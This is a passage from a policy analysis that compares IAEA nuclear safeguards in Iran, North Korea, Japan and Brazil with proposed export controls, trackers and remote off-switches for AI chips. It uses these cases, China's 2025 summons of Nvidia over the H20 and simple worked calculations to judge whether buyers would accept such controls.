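which is more than ten times the 25 kilograms that the IAEA counts as a significant quantity.

Past centrifuge production is much harder to reconstruct. When Iran removed the cameras in 2022, the IAEA estimated that it could still check Iran's declarations against its records if the gap in monitoring lasted no more than three to four weeks. By February 2025, it said it could no longer determine how many centrifuges Iran had made. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2025) explain in *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* that inspectors could count the machines installed at Natanz and Fordow, but not any that Iran had stored elsewhere.

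The same problem would arise with AI chips. After a break in monitoring, inspectors could count the chips in a data centre again, but they could not observe what the chips had done in the meantime. Suppose that a data centre has 100,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, and that monitoring stops for 30 days:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations

That is 26 times the level at which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk. Even at 40 per cent of full speed, the data centre could reach ten times that level. The owner could also copy the resulting model to another site before the inspectors returned.

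### Why some hosts kept their side of the bargain

The IAEA inspected all four countries, so the presence of an international agency cannot explain why monitoring lasted in only two. The benefits to the host varied much more between countries.

| Host | What it stood to gain | What happened to the benefit | What happened to the monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | A large fuel-cycle programme | It continued, with long delays at Rokkasho | It continued |
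| Brazil | An enrichment plant whose design stayed secret | It continued | It continued |
| Iran, 2015 deal | Relief from sanctions | The United States restored sanctions in 2018 | Iran cut it back from 2021 |
| North Korea, 1994 deal | New reactors and fuel oil | Oil deliveries stopped in December 2002 | North Korea ended it that month |

Japan and Brazil wanted plants that they would own, while Iran and North Korea depended on benefits that other countries could withdraw. Four cases are too few to prove that this difference was decisive. The oil deliveries stopped because the United States believed that North Korea had already cheated, and a government determined to build a bomb might have broken the deal anyway. Iran is better evidence because it was still meeting its commitments when the United States left the agreement.

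Protecting secrets helped at Resende, where the dispute was over a specific part of a machine. It would have helped less in North Korea, where the IAEA was looking for plutonium it suspected the state had not declared.

Acceptance also depends on how much the equipment can affect the plant's operation. The enrichment monitor at Natanz could only measure the gas, and the centrifuges kept working when Iran had it removed. A host risks less with such a device than with a control inside a chip, which it may be unable to remove without losing the use of the chip.

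### China and the H20

China takes the security risks of imported chips seriously enough that its Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 over the H20, a chip designed to comply with American export limits. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reported that the regulator wanted an explanation and supporting documents. In its notice, translated in heise online's *"Sophisticated" backdoors*, the regulator said that American lawmakers had called for tracking in exported chips and that American experts considered Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown to be mature.

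The regulator cited what Americans had said about the chips and did not describe a flaw that Chinese engineers had found. But its concern had some basis, since Representative Bill Foster had already called for rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. Supporters of location checks reassure Congress when they say that existing chips need only new firmware, but a Chinese official can hear this as an admission that the chips are ready for remote control.

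Nvidia told the Associated Press that its chips had no back doors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them" (Fortune, 2025). The following week its chief security officer, David Reber, argued publicly against building kill switches into chips because hackers and hostile governments could exploit them. He distinguished such switches from optional software that the customer controls.

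Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool fit that distinction until the company decided to require it at neoclouds abroad. The tool still doesn't switch anything off, but those customers must now accept it to remain in good standing with Nvidia.

A manufacturer's denial cannot prove to China that a chip has no hidden function. To check, Chinese engineers would have to search a secret design with tens of billions of transistors for something that might not exist, and later firmware could change the chip's behavior after they had examined it. An open design for the security processor would help, but producing one would take much longer than a manufacturer has to answer a summons.

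### Trackers in the boxes

In August 2025 Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of servers with Nvidia and AMD chips. They chose shipments they thought were at high risk of illegal diversion to China. Some of the trackers were in the packaging, and some were reportedly inside the servers.

Using a hidden tracker to catch smugglers is ordinary police work and requires no change to the chip. It also avoids the main weakness of a location check, because a smuggler who does not know about the tracker has no reason to block its signal. But the tracker stops being useful once the smuggler finds it, and its discovery gives honest buyers reason to wonder what else might be in the box. With an IAEA seal, by contrast, the host knows where the seal is and what it does.

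In the months after the summons, the Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20, and in September 2025 they reportedly told large technology companies to stop ordering another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. In November Reuters reported that new state-funded data centres would have to use Chinese chips. Distrust of American hardware may be only part of the reason, because these measures also create business for Chinese chip designers. Meanwhile, smugglers continued to find customers in China for chips the United States had banned, so evidently many buyers thought the performance was worth the risk.

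### Buyers with fewer alternatives

Countries that cannot make their own advanced chips have been more willing to accept conditions. In July 2025, Malaysia began requiring permits for the export and transit of American AI chips. That November, the United States authorised G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, subject to security and reporting requirements.

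The three governments have good reasons to cooperate, since all of them want large data centres and depend on American approval for the best chips. Iran is in a similar position at Bushehr, where inspections continue partly because the supplier demands them. Malaysia agreed to police its own trade, and the Gulf companies accepted conditions on what they do with the chips, but none of this shows that the three governments would accept hardware that a foreign government could switch off.

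### One exporter's rule or a shared one

An exporter can impose controls quickly because it does not have to persuade the buyers' governments. But those governments then have no say in the rules and no assurance that the exporter will not tighten them. The Chip Security Act would apply to chips that leave the United States, and Nvidia's new requirement for cloud companies applies only abroad. In the Hexapartite project, by contrast, Britain and the United States promised to accept the same inspections at their own centrifuge plants.

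Brazil's experience suggests that this kind of equality affects whether states accept controls. Squassoni and Fite write that Brazil joined the NPT on the assumption that it would keep its right to peaceful nuclear technology and face no further restrictions. In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed limiting exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology to countries that already had working plants. To Brazil, this looked like changing the rules after it had joined.

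Open designs and shared keys are meant to make chip controls more acceptable. If every party can examine the security processor and must approve changes to its firmware, no single exporter can secretly add a function. This arrangement works well for a device that only reports, because rivals can agree on its software and then receive the same reports.

An off-switch is much harder to share between two rivals. Suppose that the United States and China each hold a key to the licences for chips in China:

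- If both must sign each renewal, the United States can shut down the chips by refusing.
- If either signature is enough, China can renew the licences itself, and the switch does not restrain it.

A third key holder could break the deadlock. If any two of the three could renew a licence, neither rival could decide alone, but the outcome would depend on which one the third party sided with. When the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards obligations in June 2025, China and Russia voted against the resolution. A board that controlled licences could split along similar lines, and the losing side's chips would stop working.

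### Would buyers go elsewhere?

The most practical objection to foreign controls is that buyers will look for chips without them. Brazil did something similar with nuclear fuel. In the early 1970s the Nixon administration announced that it would soon stop taking orders for enriched uranium. Squassoni and Fite list this, the oil crisis and rivalry with Argentina as reasons Brazil wanted its own fuel cycle. In 1975 Brazil agreed to buy a complete one from West Germany, including enrichment and reprocessing plants. The United States could not stop the deal, but it persuaded West Germany to require safeguards on the technology. Almost 30 years later, Brazil was ready to open an enrichment plant at Resende with its own centrifuges.

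Brazil took decades to replace a foreign supplier, and many chip buyers would not try to replace theirs. Suppose an American chip does 100 units of work, and a rival at the same price, without an off-switch, does 60. A company that cared only about its average output would choose the American chip unless it expected shutdowns to eliminate more than 40 per cent of that chip's output.

A government has to think about the worst case, because a shutdown would probably affect all its American chips at once, in the middle of a crisis. It could protect itself by dividing its budget equally between the two suppliers:

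normal output = (100 ÷ 2) + (60 ÷ 2) = 80 units

output if the American chips stop = 60 ÷ 2 = 30 units

The government would lose a fifth of its normal output in exchange for keeping 30 units whatever the United States did. Those 30 units, more than a third of its computing, would run on chips outside the American control. The scheme could therefore lose much of its coverage even if buyers kept using American chips for the rest of their computing.

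A feature that only reports a chip's location gives buyers less reason to divide their orders in this way, because it could not stop a hospital or an army from using its computers. It could still expose a secret data centre.
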